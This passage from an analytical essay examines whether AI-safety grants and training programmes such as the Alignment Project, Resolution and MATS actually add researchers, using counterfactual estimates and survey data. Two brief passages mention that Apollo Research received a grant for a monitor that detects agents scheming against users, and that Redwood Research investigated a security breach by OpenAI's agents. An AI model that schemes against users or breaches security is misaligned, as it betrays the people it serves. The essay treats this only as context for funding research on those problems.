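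Researchers from other fields can reasonably keep using the tools they already know. Funders recruit statisticians because alignment researchers may not know statistical tools, and a statistician who abandoned them would be less useful. The danger is that people describe their usual research in the vocabulary of alignment without changing it. A funder can check for this by asking whether anybody working on AI systems could use the result. UK AISI tried to do this at the application stage with its actionability criterion, which required clear outputs and a path to practical use.

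Whether the old fields lost anything depends on the same question. A new theorem about categories of random processes is a contribution to category theory whoever paid for it. If half of a project's output is equally useful to the researcher's old field, and colleagues take up the other half of what the researcher would have done, the old field loses nothing. On the invented numbers used earlier, a year from another field would then be worth 0.50 instead of 0.45, a small difference. But if the project stays so close to the old work that it does only half as much for safety, q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and so does the value of the year. A funder who values the other field at a tenth of safety should therefore worry much more about projects that are irrelevant to safety than about the other field's loss.

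No one seems to have measured these losses. In most of the named cases they look small, because the professors kept their chairs and will keep teaching and supervising. Without the grants, most of the students and postdocs on them would probably have worked on something closer to the professor's earlier research. Both economic theory and particle physics train more people than they have permanent jobs for, so another young researcher could usually replace one who left. Work on a particular topic may be harder to replace than a researcher if only two or three laboratories were doing it.

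A few researchers leave their original fields for good. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician, gave up a tenured post to apply singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn, to alignment. His old department could in principle hire a replacement. He is a much clearer gain for safety than an economist on a two-year grant, especially since Madsen and Nielsen found that British scientists mostly returned to their earlier interests when a grant ended. ARIA already lists some of its theory projects as closed, including those led by Ohad Kammar at Edinburgh and Fabio Zanasi at University College London. These researchers' next few papers could begin to show whether the theorists in Safeguarded AI have stayed with the subject.

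### The pivot penalty

Researchers who leave their usual subject tend to produce work with less impact. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, found this pattern in 25.8 million papers from across the sciences, and in patents too.

To measure how far an author had moved, they compared the mix of journals cited in each paper with the mix in that author's papers from the previous three years. They used cosine similarity, as Madsen and Nielsen did for topics, but subtracted the result from 1, so a higher score means a bigger move.

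For example, suppose that 80% of an economist's earlier citations went to an economics journal and 20% to a statistics journal. The economist now writes a paper on AI that divides its citations equally between the economics journal and a machine-learning journal. The pivot is

1 − (0.8 × 0.5) / (√0.68 × √0.5)

or about 0.31. Had the economist cited only the machine-learning journal, it would have been 1.

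Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty for large pivots has grown over the past five decades and appears in almost every field, at every career stage, and in work with and without grants.

One possible explanation is that people change topics when their research is going badly, in which case the change itself might do no harm. To test this, Hill and colleagues looked at researchers who changed topics because of outside events. Some had built on papers that journals later retracted, which pushed them away from their old topics. They too did worse after moving. COVID-19 instead drew people in from almost every discipline. Papers about COVID attracted many citations, but those by authors who had moved further from their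 earlier work still tended to do worse than the others.

COVID is probably the closest parallel to alignment, because a sudden need brought in both money and outsiders. If hits were a fair measure of worth, a researcher who made the largest possible pivot would be about 30% as productive as one who barely pivoted. If q were 0.3 instead of 0.5, a year from another field would be worth 0.25 instead of 0.45.

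But few of the researchers in the UK programmes are likely to make the largest pivot. An economist who uses mechanism design to study AI will still cite mostly economics journals, and a category theorist who applies category theory to AI should still cite mostly mathematics journals. By this measure they have barely moved, and the study's results would imply only a small penalty. The larger penalties would apply to people who stop using their old field's methods, such as a biologist who starts training language models.

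Citations may also understate the value of a newcomer's work to alignment, because a small field has few researchers to cite it. A cryptographer might prove that a popular method for checking AI systems can't work, and save two companies a year of effort, without being cited by more than thirty papers. Comparing a newcomer's citations with those from their old field can also mislead. A physicist whose alignment papers are cited less than their physics papers has lost something personally, but a safety funder wants to know whether the alignment papers are better than whatever else the money would have funded.

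Hill and colleagues found fewer rare successes among people who had moved a long way from their earlier work, at least as measured by citations. This weakens a common argument for funding outsiders, which is that they fail more often but occasionally produce something insiders would never have thought of, so a funder should accept a low average for the sake of the rare success.

People who already work on alignment don't face the penalty for changing fields, which seems to favour funding them, but they are also more likely to do the work without a grant. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared scientists whose applications for ordinary NIH grants scored just above and just below the funding line. Most had probably proposed work in fields they already knew. A grant of about $1.7 million led to roughly one extra publication over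 five years, an increase of 7%. The effect was probably this small because many of those who missed out found other money.

The best researcher to fund may not be the most productive one. Suppose an alignment veteran produces work worth 1 unit a year but has an 80% chance of doing the same work with someone else's funding. The grant then adds about 0.2, less than the 0.25 from a newcomer subject to the full pivot penalty. If the chance is 50%, the grant adds about 0.5, and the veteran is the better choice even over a newcomer worth 0.45. This calculation ignores what the other funder does with the money it saves. If that funder also supports good alignment research, the veteran could easily be the better choice in the 80% case too.

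### Researchers who were already moving into AI

Academics have been taking up AI for years without help from alignment funders. *Oil & Water?* (Duede et al., 2024) examined about 80 million papers in 20 fields and found that the number engaging with AI rose roughly thirteenfold between 1985 and 2022, a period mostly before ChatGPT. By 2025, a funder who invited economists and physicists to work on AI would have received some applications from people who were already moving into it.

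Several of the named awards went to researchers who had begun moving towards AI before the Alignment Project funded them. De Luca and Silverstein first published their optimiser in 2022, the year of Ganguli's earlier alignment grant, and Bergemann and Smolin were writing about language models before UK AISI asked economists to do so. Anyone who compared their papers from 2018 and 2027 might wrongly credit the Alignment Project with the move.

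The grants could still have changed which questions about AI these people worked on. Suppose a physicist has already learned machine learning and, without a grant, would have spent the next year making training more efficient. The grant then moves a year of work out of capabilities research. The physicist already has most of the skills, so we use an invented q of 0.7. The year is then worth 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.80, nearly twice the 0.45 for a colleague who would have stayed in physics. If the physicist would instead have used neural networks to search for dark matter, the year comes from another field and is worth 0.65.

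The winners are best compared with the researchers whose proposals, roughly 40 in all, were shortlisted but not funded. These researchers had also convinced UK AISI that their ideas were promising and had a chance to develop them with a sponsor. If most of the unfunded researchers from other fields are now publishing on AI but few on alignment, the grants probably had more effect on which AI topics the winners studied than on whether they studied AI.

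## Researchers who came from other safety projects

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to the alignment nonprofit Resolution. The foundation had expected to make more than $140 million in technical safety grants in all of 2025. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). All seven of Resolution's founders already worked on AI safety. If Resolution also hired its other staff from within the field, and nobody replaced the people who moved, the grant would not increase the number of people working on AI safety.

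### Where Resolution's people worked before

In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) described Resolution's founders as researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit started in October 2023 that applies singular learning theory to alignment. Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

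Resolution named its founders in its launch post. A profile of one founder, Alex Holness-Tofts, on the website of the research training programme MATS also lists a role at UK AISI.

| Founder | Earlier post | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK AISI | UK AISI advertised a broader research post in June 2026 |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, UK AISI | No known successor |
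| Jacob Pfau | Alignment team, UK AISI | No known successor |
| Daniel Murfet | Head of research, Timaeus | Work continues at Resolution |
| Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi | Timaeus | Work continues at Resolution |

More researchers from both groups followed. The move may not have changed the research of those from Timaeus very much. Without Resolution, they would most likely have spent the year on singular learning theory, and learning theory is one of Resolution's main subjects. Coefficient Giving was already funding some of this work. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two grants to Timaeus in January 2025, totalling $1,557,000. These researchers would therefore probably have done much the same work with other funding.

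Resolution has since added a team for agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of minds that reason about themselves and the world. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen named the other members as Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They plan to continue in the spirit of the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant used to work. MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024, so it no longer had such a team for them to leave. Without Resolution, most of the five would presumably have continued with the subject on smaller grants, though some might eventually have left it for a steadier job.

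The founders probably didn't leave their old jobs because of Coefficient Giving's money either. They were still hoping to raise $100 million to $150 million when they launched. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, only six weeks passed between the first conversation with the foundation and confirmation of the grant. If the foundation had refused, the founders would probably have looked for other donors and run a smaller organisation in the meantime. The grant therefore affected how many people Resolution could hire later more than it affected where its founders worked.

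Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. At $400,000 per person per year, the figure used earlier for a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, 60 people would cost $24 million a year. The $108 million that Coefficient Giving promised unconditionally would cover 60 people for four and a half years if Resolution spent nothing on compute, but it expects to spend a lot. The other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and on how much compute it needs.

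### What happened to the posts at UK AISI

Irving would have left UK AISI anyway. He told 80,000 Hours that he was moving back to the United States because it was better for his partner. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he would stay on as an adviser, and invited any experienced research director to "come and do my job".

By the end of that job, Irving was spending about 20% of his time on alignment and 80% on advising most of the institute's other research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risks. Leading Resolution full time shifts up to 80% of his time from other safety work to alignment, depending on how much advising he still does. A count that doesn't separate alignment from other safety work would show no change.

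In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered £230,000 to £240,000 a year for someone to lead the institute alongside its director, set its technical direction and advise ministers. The job is the closest thing to a replacement for Irving's, although UK AISI did not describe it that way. In August, the institute appointed a new director, Henry de Zoete, and a chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The government biography *Nate Burnikell* lists his previous job as deputy director of the institute's research unit, so his appointment opened another senior research post.

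The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not seem to have announced a chief research officer. Its job board was still inviting expressions of interest from research directors on 12 October. In late November, de Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as the institute's directors. No new co-leader signed it, but that is only weak evidence that the post was empty.

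The October board also had one vacancy under "Alignment", to lead work on how AI agents could cause harm and what the government could do about it. The AI Security Institute had been recruiting for that team since February, when Irving was advising it, and wanted the team to look beyond traditional alignment work. This job was not a replacement for Pfau. A vacancy on the alignment red team could have been a replacement or an expansion.

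Irving told 80,000 Hours that UK AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. So a vacancy chain that starts with a junior post there will often end quickly, with someone new to the field. A chain that starts with a chief scientist is more likely to pass through another safety organisation or an AI company, or to stall for months. If UK AISI eventually fills both kinds of post, its staff numbers will recover sooner than its level of experience.

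### What a move can add

Even if the old post stays empty, a move between projects adds something if the researcher gets more done in the new one. Using the invented numbers from earlier, a year from a newcomer is worth 0.45. A safety researcher who leaves an empty post behind would have to become 45% more productive for the move to add as much. If newcomers eventually fill 60% of such vacancies, as in the earlier example, an 18% improvement is enough.

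#### Closer colleagues

Resolution's founders expect the improvement to come partly from working together. Singular learning theory might show when during training developers can best influence a model, but not what behaviour they should aim for. Scalable oversight might supply that information, but its designers need to know which habits a model is likely to learn. People in one building can talk every day, whereas separate organisations that shared ideas every six months would have time for only four to six exchanges if superintelligence arrived in two to three years, as Irving expects.

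This is a plausible reason to merge, but the two groups had already worked together while in separate organisations, and the founders cite that experience as a reason for merging. Only what the groups achieve beyond that earlier collaboration can count as a benefit of the merger.

One large organisation may also pursue fewer ideas than several small ones. To prevent this, Resolution plans to give a handful of research directors substantial control over their own direction, culture and hiring.

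#### Compute and security

Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, with AI systems doing much of the mathematics and many of the experiments. That takes a lot of computing power and may require access to unreleased models, which companies may refuse to share with an outside group that lacks strong security. A large organisation can spread the cost of security across many projects.

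A funder could buy compute for small teams where they already are, as Open Philanthropy did when it offered money only for research expenses. It would be harder to give each team the security of a large organisation. If access to unreleased models turns out to matter a lot, the need for that security may be the best reason to bring people together.

Gillen's team joined Resolution partly to speed up its own research with AI, but Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help. Gillen worried that a group focused on automating research might end up making AI more capable. Gillen's best guess was that Resolution would avoid this, but the team did not want its arrival taken as an endorsement of everything else there. If the worry proves right, moving people to Resolution could do harm even if they become more productive.

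#### Independence

Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits. He argues that the companies already have plenty of safety researchers, so one more adds less there, and that colleagues would partly "pick up the slack" after a departure. In the terms used earlier, r is high, so most of the value of the old work survives and the move adds nearly a full year to safety.

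When Irving left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety work he would have wanted to do belonged inside companies, because they had better access to the largest models. He now calls this "a bad take" and says groupthink helps keep company safety teams within a narrow range of strategies. Resolution adds that it is easier to raise the alarm from outside if alignment proves too hard. Irving knows both settings well, but he was recruiting for an independent organisation when he gave the interview.

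None of the founders came to Resolution directly from an AI company, so independence from AI companies can't explain much of the value of their moves. Those who left UK AISI gave up an advantage of working for a government. Irving told 80,000 Hours that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, and that UK AISI could get a hearing for outside groups' research by presenting it along with its own.

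Resolution also started with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. It hopes to raise larger sums from several sources, and noted that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market listing could soon bring a lot of new money into safety. Relying on wealth from AI companies may make it harder to criticise them, although a gift from a former employee carries fewer obligations than a job.

#### People from outside

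Resolution could also enlarge the field directly. Irving hopes to recruit ordinary machine-learning engineers and "a decent number" of strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists. As a hypothetical example, it could grow to 60 staff, with 20 from other fields and 40 from other safety projects.

| What happens to the 40 people's old posts and productivity | Worth per year |
|---|---|
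| Posts stay empty, no change in productivity | 9.0 |
| 60% of vacancies bring in a newcomer | 19.8 |
| The same, and the 40 become 25% more productive | 29.8 |

With all 60 people at work, the gain would equal 9 to 30 years of work by established safety researchers, at a cost of roughly $0.8 million to $2.7 million per year of work. The 20 people from other fields account for 9 of those years in every row of the table. Hiring more people from other fields would raise the worst case the most, doubling it to 18 years if they made up 40 of the 60.

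### Grants to teams that already existed

Most grants to existing safety organisations don't involve any visible move by researchers. The money may pay for a new post, cover somebody's existing salary or keep the whole team from shutting down, and readers can rarely tell which from the award announcement.

LawZero's award from the Alignment Project is one example. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit in June 2025, a month before UK AISI opened the competition. Its project concerns Scientist AI, which LawZero is designing to be safe from the start. One component tracks the source and reliability of information on the web so that the model can separate fact from opinion. Two others, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them, communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

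When UK AISI announced the award, it said LawZero was already developing Scientist AI. The award therefore probably let existing staff do more, or paid for extra people on a project that would have gone ahead in some form, and it doesn't seem to have changed anyone's direction. UK AISI did not mention hiring, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced 11 grants from its AI Safety Fund in December 2025. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the total at over $5 million, an average of about $450,000 per grant. The average grant would pay for about one year of a researcher's work at $400,000 a year, or two or three years at a cheaper organisation. Four of the grantees were universities, and at least three were established safety or biosecurity groups: Apollo Research,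 FAR.AI and SecureBio.

Apollo Research's grant was for software that monitors an AI agent for signs that it is scheming against its users, without access to the agent's internal state. In January 2026, Apollo's website listed a large team and advertised open positions, so the grant could have paid for an existing employee or a new hire. Apollo already specialised in studying scheming, so the grant probably only slightly changed what some of its staff worked on that year.

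The grant was small next to FAR.AI's other income. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that FAR.AI secured over $30 million of commitments in 2025, which was about 66 times the AI Safety Fund's average grant. FAR.AI planned to use that money for a significant expansion, so hiring is the most likely effect of the larger sum. Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, directly or through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also supported both FAR.AI and the AI Safety Fund, so this grant too may be close to the null case.

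The application process also favours teams that already have money. The fund opened its calls in late 2024, about a year before the Forum announced the winners. An organisation with other grants can survive a long wait, but someone who needs the money before quitting a job in physics may have to give up. A six-week timeline like Resolution's would have suited that person much better, but few newcomers are in a position to request $160 million.

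Grants that keep a team going can matter more than they seem to, because they can have an effect even when nobody changes jobs. Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. The effect of renewing such a grant depends on what would happen without it. If the staff would join capabilities teams, renewal keeps those years of work out of capabilities research. If they would find safety jobs elsewhere, it prevents a reshuffle, and if another donor would step in, it only changes who pays.

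### Twenty-four new organisations in a year

Many other organisations were looking for people when Resolution launched. A hand-built record of AI safety events from 2005 to June 2026 lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, more than in any other year, and seven in 2025. Many of the new organisations were specialist groups of one to five people. If all of them were that small, those founded in 2024 needed 24 to 120 people in total at the start, compared with the 40 to 80 that Resolution hopes to employ.

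The compiler searched for recent events much more thoroughly than for early ones, which exaggerates the peak. The record also doesn't show where the founders had worked or how many people they later hired. Some of the organisations were startups that sell interpretability or security tools to companies and could hire engineers from the wider software industry. Eight organisations closed or changed direction between 2024 and mid-2026, which made some experienced people available for other jobs.

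Each new group needed a leader, and fewer people can lead alignment research than can join it. Coefficient Giving is looking for more leaders. In a 2026 call named *Project Tailwind*, it invites founders to start ambitious safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns". Founders who leave companies outside the field add to it, but if a founder already runs a small alignment team, that team may not be able to replace them.

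### What the old teams can lose

ARC, the theory group that Paul Christiano founded, had five full-time researchers in August 2025, so losing one would have cut its research staff by a fifth. UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, so one departure would reduce that number by less than 1%. In a group as small as ARC, one person may also be the only one who understands a line of research, so hiring a replacement may not save the project.

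Resolution also acknowledged in its launch post that funders struggle to spend money because there are too few experienced researchers to found new teams, and that it may worsen the shortage by "attempting to recruit the same people". This is the clearest statement anyone involved has made about how such recruiting harms other projects. Neither UK AISI nor Timaeus seems to have published an account of what it lost. Timaeus had little reason to object, since its own leaders were among those who moved.

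The most serious loss may be the second round of the Alignment Project, which did not go ahead as planned in the summer of 2026. By then, the project's strategy and operations lead had left for Resolution, along with UK AISI's chief scientist and other members of its alignment team. If these departures caused the cancellation, the field may have lost far more than a few researcher-years, because the first round funded 60 projects, including some by newcomers. But UK AISI also changed its director that summer, and a tighter budget or new priorities could have stopped the second round even if everyone had stayed.

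The move also changed what these people do. Irving described the alignment team's work at UK AISI as a bet on field building, and said Resolution was "pivoting more to the machines". Holness-Tofts had spent years helping people enter the field, including through a headhunting service at 80,000 Hours that made more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance. If Holness-Tofts now recruits mainly for Resolution, other organisations lose a source of newcomers. Resolution's small budget for grants to outside researchers could make up for some of this.

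Funders can also bid against each other, or against themselves. Suppose ten researchers at small nonprofits cost $200,000 a year each, and a new organisation offers to spend $400,000 a year on each. Whether they move or their employers match the offer, donors pay $2 million a year more for the same ten researchers. When the same foundation supports both organisations, as Coefficient Giving did with Timaeus and Resolution, it pays the increase itself.

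But higher pay isn't wasted if it keeps people in the field. If two of the ten would otherwise have joined capabilities teams, the extra $2 million buys two researcher-years, each worth about 1 on the earlier numbers. At $1 million each, they are expensive next to $400,000 for an ordinary researcher-year, but that may be reasonable for senior people who are hard to replace. Better pay might also attract mathematicians or engineers who would never have considered a nonprofit salary.

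Beginners may lose the most. Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and it accepts that this could leave them with fewer opportunities. Gillen's team hopes to take interns and junior researchers, but only after it has recruited more experienced people. The senior researchers who leave small teams for Resolution are often the ones who would have supervised beginners on those teams. A team that can no longer train beginners has to fill its next vacancy with an experienced researcher, most likely from another safety project.

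## Students and career changers who entered through funded training

Beginners who can't find a place on a small safety team can apply to a funded training programme. The best known is MATS, which gives people a few months of supervised research. MATS (2026) reports that over 500 researchers have taken part since late 2021.

Students and career changers are hard to sort into capabilities research, other fields and other safety projects, because many of them have no research field to leave. In its retrospective on winter 2023–24, MATS reported that almost half of its 63 participants were students and that only 10% had finished a doctorate. A physics undergraduate might become a teacher, a trader or a safety researcher, so a year of that person's safety research doesn't necessarily take a year of research away from physics. Career changers do have an occupation, but a software engineer who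 has already resigned to study alignment has left software whether or not a programme admits them.

Twelve weeks of training is less than a quarter of a researcher-year, so a programme's effect depends mostly on what people do in the years afterwards. The work they give up can differ between the two periods. A student might give up a summer internship for the training and, two years later, a job at a bank to do alignment research.

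### What the programmes pay for and whom they admit

For winter 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. That is about $1,600 a week, less than half of what OpenAI's current fellowship pays. Participants on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on compute. Each participant has a mentor from an AI company, a nonprofit or a government institute, and about three-quarters stay for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS's *Summer 2026* put that summer's round at 120 participants. Their first 12 weeks would come to about 28 researcher-years, and if three-quarters of them stayed six more months, that would add 45.

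Other programmes pay for less. ARENA runs a course in London on the machine-learning skills that safety work needs. According to ARENA, 29 people attended in person in January and February 2026. SPAR, a remote research programme, pays no stipend but lets people take part alongside a job or a degree. It still accepted about 300 applicants in one round, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Much of the time they spend on SPAR presumably comes out of evenings and weekends rather than other research.

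Training also takes time from people who already work on safety. In the winter 2023–24 survey, 74% of MATS mentors said they would otherwise have spent the time on their existing projects. Participants averaged three hours a week with a mentor. For 63 participants over ten weeks, that is nearly 1,900 hours, or about one researcher-year. Mentors spent less time than this if they met several participants at once, and more if they also read drafts.

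MATS recruits undergraduates, doctoral students, policy staff and engineers, from beginners to technical leads. It doesn't require experience in machine learning, and many past participants came from mathematics, physics or security studies. But it expects applicants to already know about the risks from AI and be committed to reducing them, so even those new to safety research may have decided to enter the field before applying.

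*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* makes a similar point about grants to mid-career professionals: "The grant funds the transition; something else has to spark it." It praises Praxis, an event with no application process, whose organisers sought out champion debaters and introduced them to AI safety. A debater who then took up safety work would more clearly have come from outside the field than most MATS applicants.

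### What participants expected to do instead

Programmes publish little about participants' previous jobs, but at the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked participants what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist, which is close to asking where they came from. MATS reported the four answers below.

| Expected activity without MATS | Share | Likely source of the time |
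|---|---|---|
| Alignment research without a mentor | 24% | Safety research |
| A job at a technology company, outside alignment | 21% | Another field or capabilities research |
| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% | Safety research |
| Classes | 13% | A career not yet settled |

About 37% therefore expected to do alignment research anyway. For them, MATS adds only the benefit of mentoring, colleagues and compute. As an invented example, suppose a beginner does 0.3 as much work as an established researcher when working alone and 0.5 as much with a mentor. A year of support then adds 0.2, less than half of the 0.45 for a newcomer from another field in the earlier example.

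The technology jobs are harder to classify. One participant would have kept a day job as a machine-learning research engineer, publishing papers and developing products, which sounds like capabilities work. Another expected to have a regular software job. A third considered an AI lab but admitted this might not have been realistic.

Without MATS, one participant would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar safety programme, and without either would have continued doctoral research. A study of one programme can therefore give a very different answer from a study of all of them together, because this person's time came from another safety programme if only MATS is considered, and from a doctorate if both are.

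### What 647 alumni had done before and after

Christopher Clay used profiles to look up the careers of 647 current and past participants in nine fellowships that could lead straight to a job, rather than asking them what they might otherwise have done. MATS was the largest, with 218 people. Several of the others were in policy or journalism, so the dataset covers more than alignment research.

Of the 647, 80 people (12.4%) had done another fellowship before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. Clay concluded that fellowships mostly take people from outside the usual sequence of programmes. Those people may still have come from within AI safety, because the 87.6% with no earlier fellowship would include any doctoral students already working on alignment and any employees of safety nonprofits who hadn't done one.

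The order in which people took fellowships varied. Among MATS participants, 15.1% had done another fellowship before and 6.9% did one after. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 9.5% had done another before and 20.2% did one after, which suggests that ERA is more often a first step. The figures for later fellowships will rise somewhat, because current participants haven't had time for another.

Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the group, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Some of them may do policy or security work, so this isn't a count of capabilities researchers. The estimate is rough because Clay produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged who worked in AI safety without a formal definition.

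Even an exact figure wouldn't show how the fellowships affected these people's careers. The fellowships drew people away from such roles if 10% would have worked in them without a fellowship, but helped to staff the labs if only 2% would have. Clay listed what share would have entered AI safety without a fellowship as the most important question the data couldn't yet answer.

### An audit of 17 programmes

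In 2026, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety audited what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, or chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave the full cost of each outcome. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, reported that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define the term.

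AI Safety Camp, one of the cheapest programmes, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessment estimated that 5–10% of participants plausibly became safety researchers, but noted that the camp attracts people already interested in the field, who might have entered it anyway.

The auditor considered MATS one of the most open programmes. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four rounds, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research, either for an employer or independently. People who have left the field have less reason to answer the survey. If only half of the non-respondents were doing alignment research, the share for all alumni would be about 63%.

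The same problem affects the survey's figure for capabilities work, which was 1.4%, or one person. MATS first published 7%, then found that two of the five people counted hadn't finished the programme in the period covered and two others had replied late. With the late replies included, the figure is three out of 74.

In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. That may be true, but the question was only about the stipend. An unpaid participant would still have had a mentor, housing and meals, and might have done something quite different if there had been no programme. When MATS followed up on similar answers in an earlier survey, some alumni explained that they had savings or a job to return to. A survey of alumni also misses people who couldn't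 afford to take part on the stipend offered.

The answers were more useful for setting the stipend. MATS had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after the earlier survey, which allowed the program to accept about 18 more people.

The audit covered only published evidence. A MATS staff member replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. ML4Good, which runs bootcamps and wasn't among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment. That assessment also had no comparison group, but ML4Good aimed to include one for its next cohort.

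### When a placement adds a researcher

The auditor proposed asking whether a person who gets a safety job after a programme would have got one anyway, and whether the job would otherwise have gone to someone equally good. A placement enlarges the field only if the answer to both questions is no.

At the end of ARENA's eighth course, six participants had full-time safety jobs due to start within four months. According to ARENA, all six had confirmed their offers before the course began, so the course didn't get them hired, though it may have made them better at those jobs.

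The second question is whether employers could have filled the posts with equally good people, which also arises for the posts that grantees leave. Suppose 100 alumni take safety jobs and 50 of them would have done so without the programme (the numbers are invented). If employers had an equally good second choice for 30 of the other 50 posts, the programme added at most 20 researchers.

In 2025, MATS surveyed alumni about how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. The most common answer was better skills (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills make someone more useful in any job, while a stronger CV may only help them beat another applicant, although it can also help an employer find the better candidate with less work.

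The answer to the second question also depends on the job. Weronika Żurek, whose hiring review the auditor cited, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research programmes in 2026, and thought the field was short of senior mentors, managers and grantmakers. Clay similarly argued in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* that research is not the scarcest skill. If they are right, a junior research post will usually have a good second candidate, so most placements in such posts will fail the second half of the test.

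Trainees who become founders create new posts instead of filling existing ones. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an organisation or a research team, and one told MATS that Apollo Research would not exist without the programme. Starting Apollo did not take a job from another candidate, though Apollo had to draw its later hires from elsewhere.

None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second question. The auditor suggested asking hiring managers, when they fill a post, who else was a finalist and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. 80,000 Hours came close to this when it reported that 15 of its headhunting placements went to people the employers weren't otherwise considering.

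### Speed and random admission

The MATS staff member objected that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have arrived eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said it had done so by one to six months.

Helping someone enter the field sooner has some value, but usually less than bringing in someone who would never have entered otherwise. If 100 people each start six months sooner, the field gains 50 researcher-years, whereas 20 additional people who stay for five years add 100. The extra half-year of research replaces whatever the person would have done while still trying to get in, such as working in software, taking a course or sending out applications.

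One critic, used to the standards of global health research, suggested that MATS should admit people at random from among its best applicants for one round, then track both those it admitted and those it turned down. Any later difference between the groups would be due to the programme or to chance. A staff member thought the drawbacks were too great, arguing that there may be only a few years left before AGI, so every cohort matters. Mentors volunteer their time and choose whom they work with, and they might leave if MATS gave them weaker people. The most important results also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

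The critic admitted that random admission would be a bit unfair to the strongest applicants. Another participant replied that the ranking of the best candidates is largely noise, so a lottery announced in advance would be fair enough.

Application records give some support to that reply. An analysis by MATS (2026) found that application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive rounds. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but not how well they did. These ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted, so they don't show that it could pick at random from everyone who applies. But mentors would probably lose little from a lottery confined to the last few names on each of their lists.

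### Comparing people on either side of the line

The auditor preferred a regression discontinuity design, which uses past admissions decisions and doesn't require changing how applicants are admitted. It assumes that applicants who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed out are nearly the same, apart from the place on the programme.

1. The evaluators choose an outcome and publish it before they see any data. The auditor suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure.
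2. They collect the scores that applicants received and find the cut-off for admission.
3. They look up what people on both sides of the cut-off are doing, using public profiles and papers. Whoever classifies the jobs should not know who got in.
4. They estimate how the outcome changes with the score, and measure the jump at the cut-off.

In its simplest form, the last step fits the equation

share in safety work = a + b × (score − cut-off) + c × admitted

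where "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. The term b captures the fact that stronger applicants do better anyway, and c is the effect of the programme at the cut-off.

For example, suppose the cut-off is 70. Among rejected applicants, the share who end up in safety work rises steadily from 10% at a score of 40 to 40% just below 70. Among those admitted, it rises steadily from 60% just above the cut-off to 70% at a score of 80. The effect of admission is the jump at the cut-off, which is 20 percentage points. If applicants were spread evenly over these scores, comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would give 65% against 25%, a gap of 40 points, which is twice the real effect.

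Applicants just below the cutoff correspond to what *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* calls near misses, people who would have been a good fit if the programme had had room. Following them would also show whether they stay interested in safety after being rejected, as the rejected applicants in Sweden stayed close to the topic of the call.

#### Finding the right cut-off

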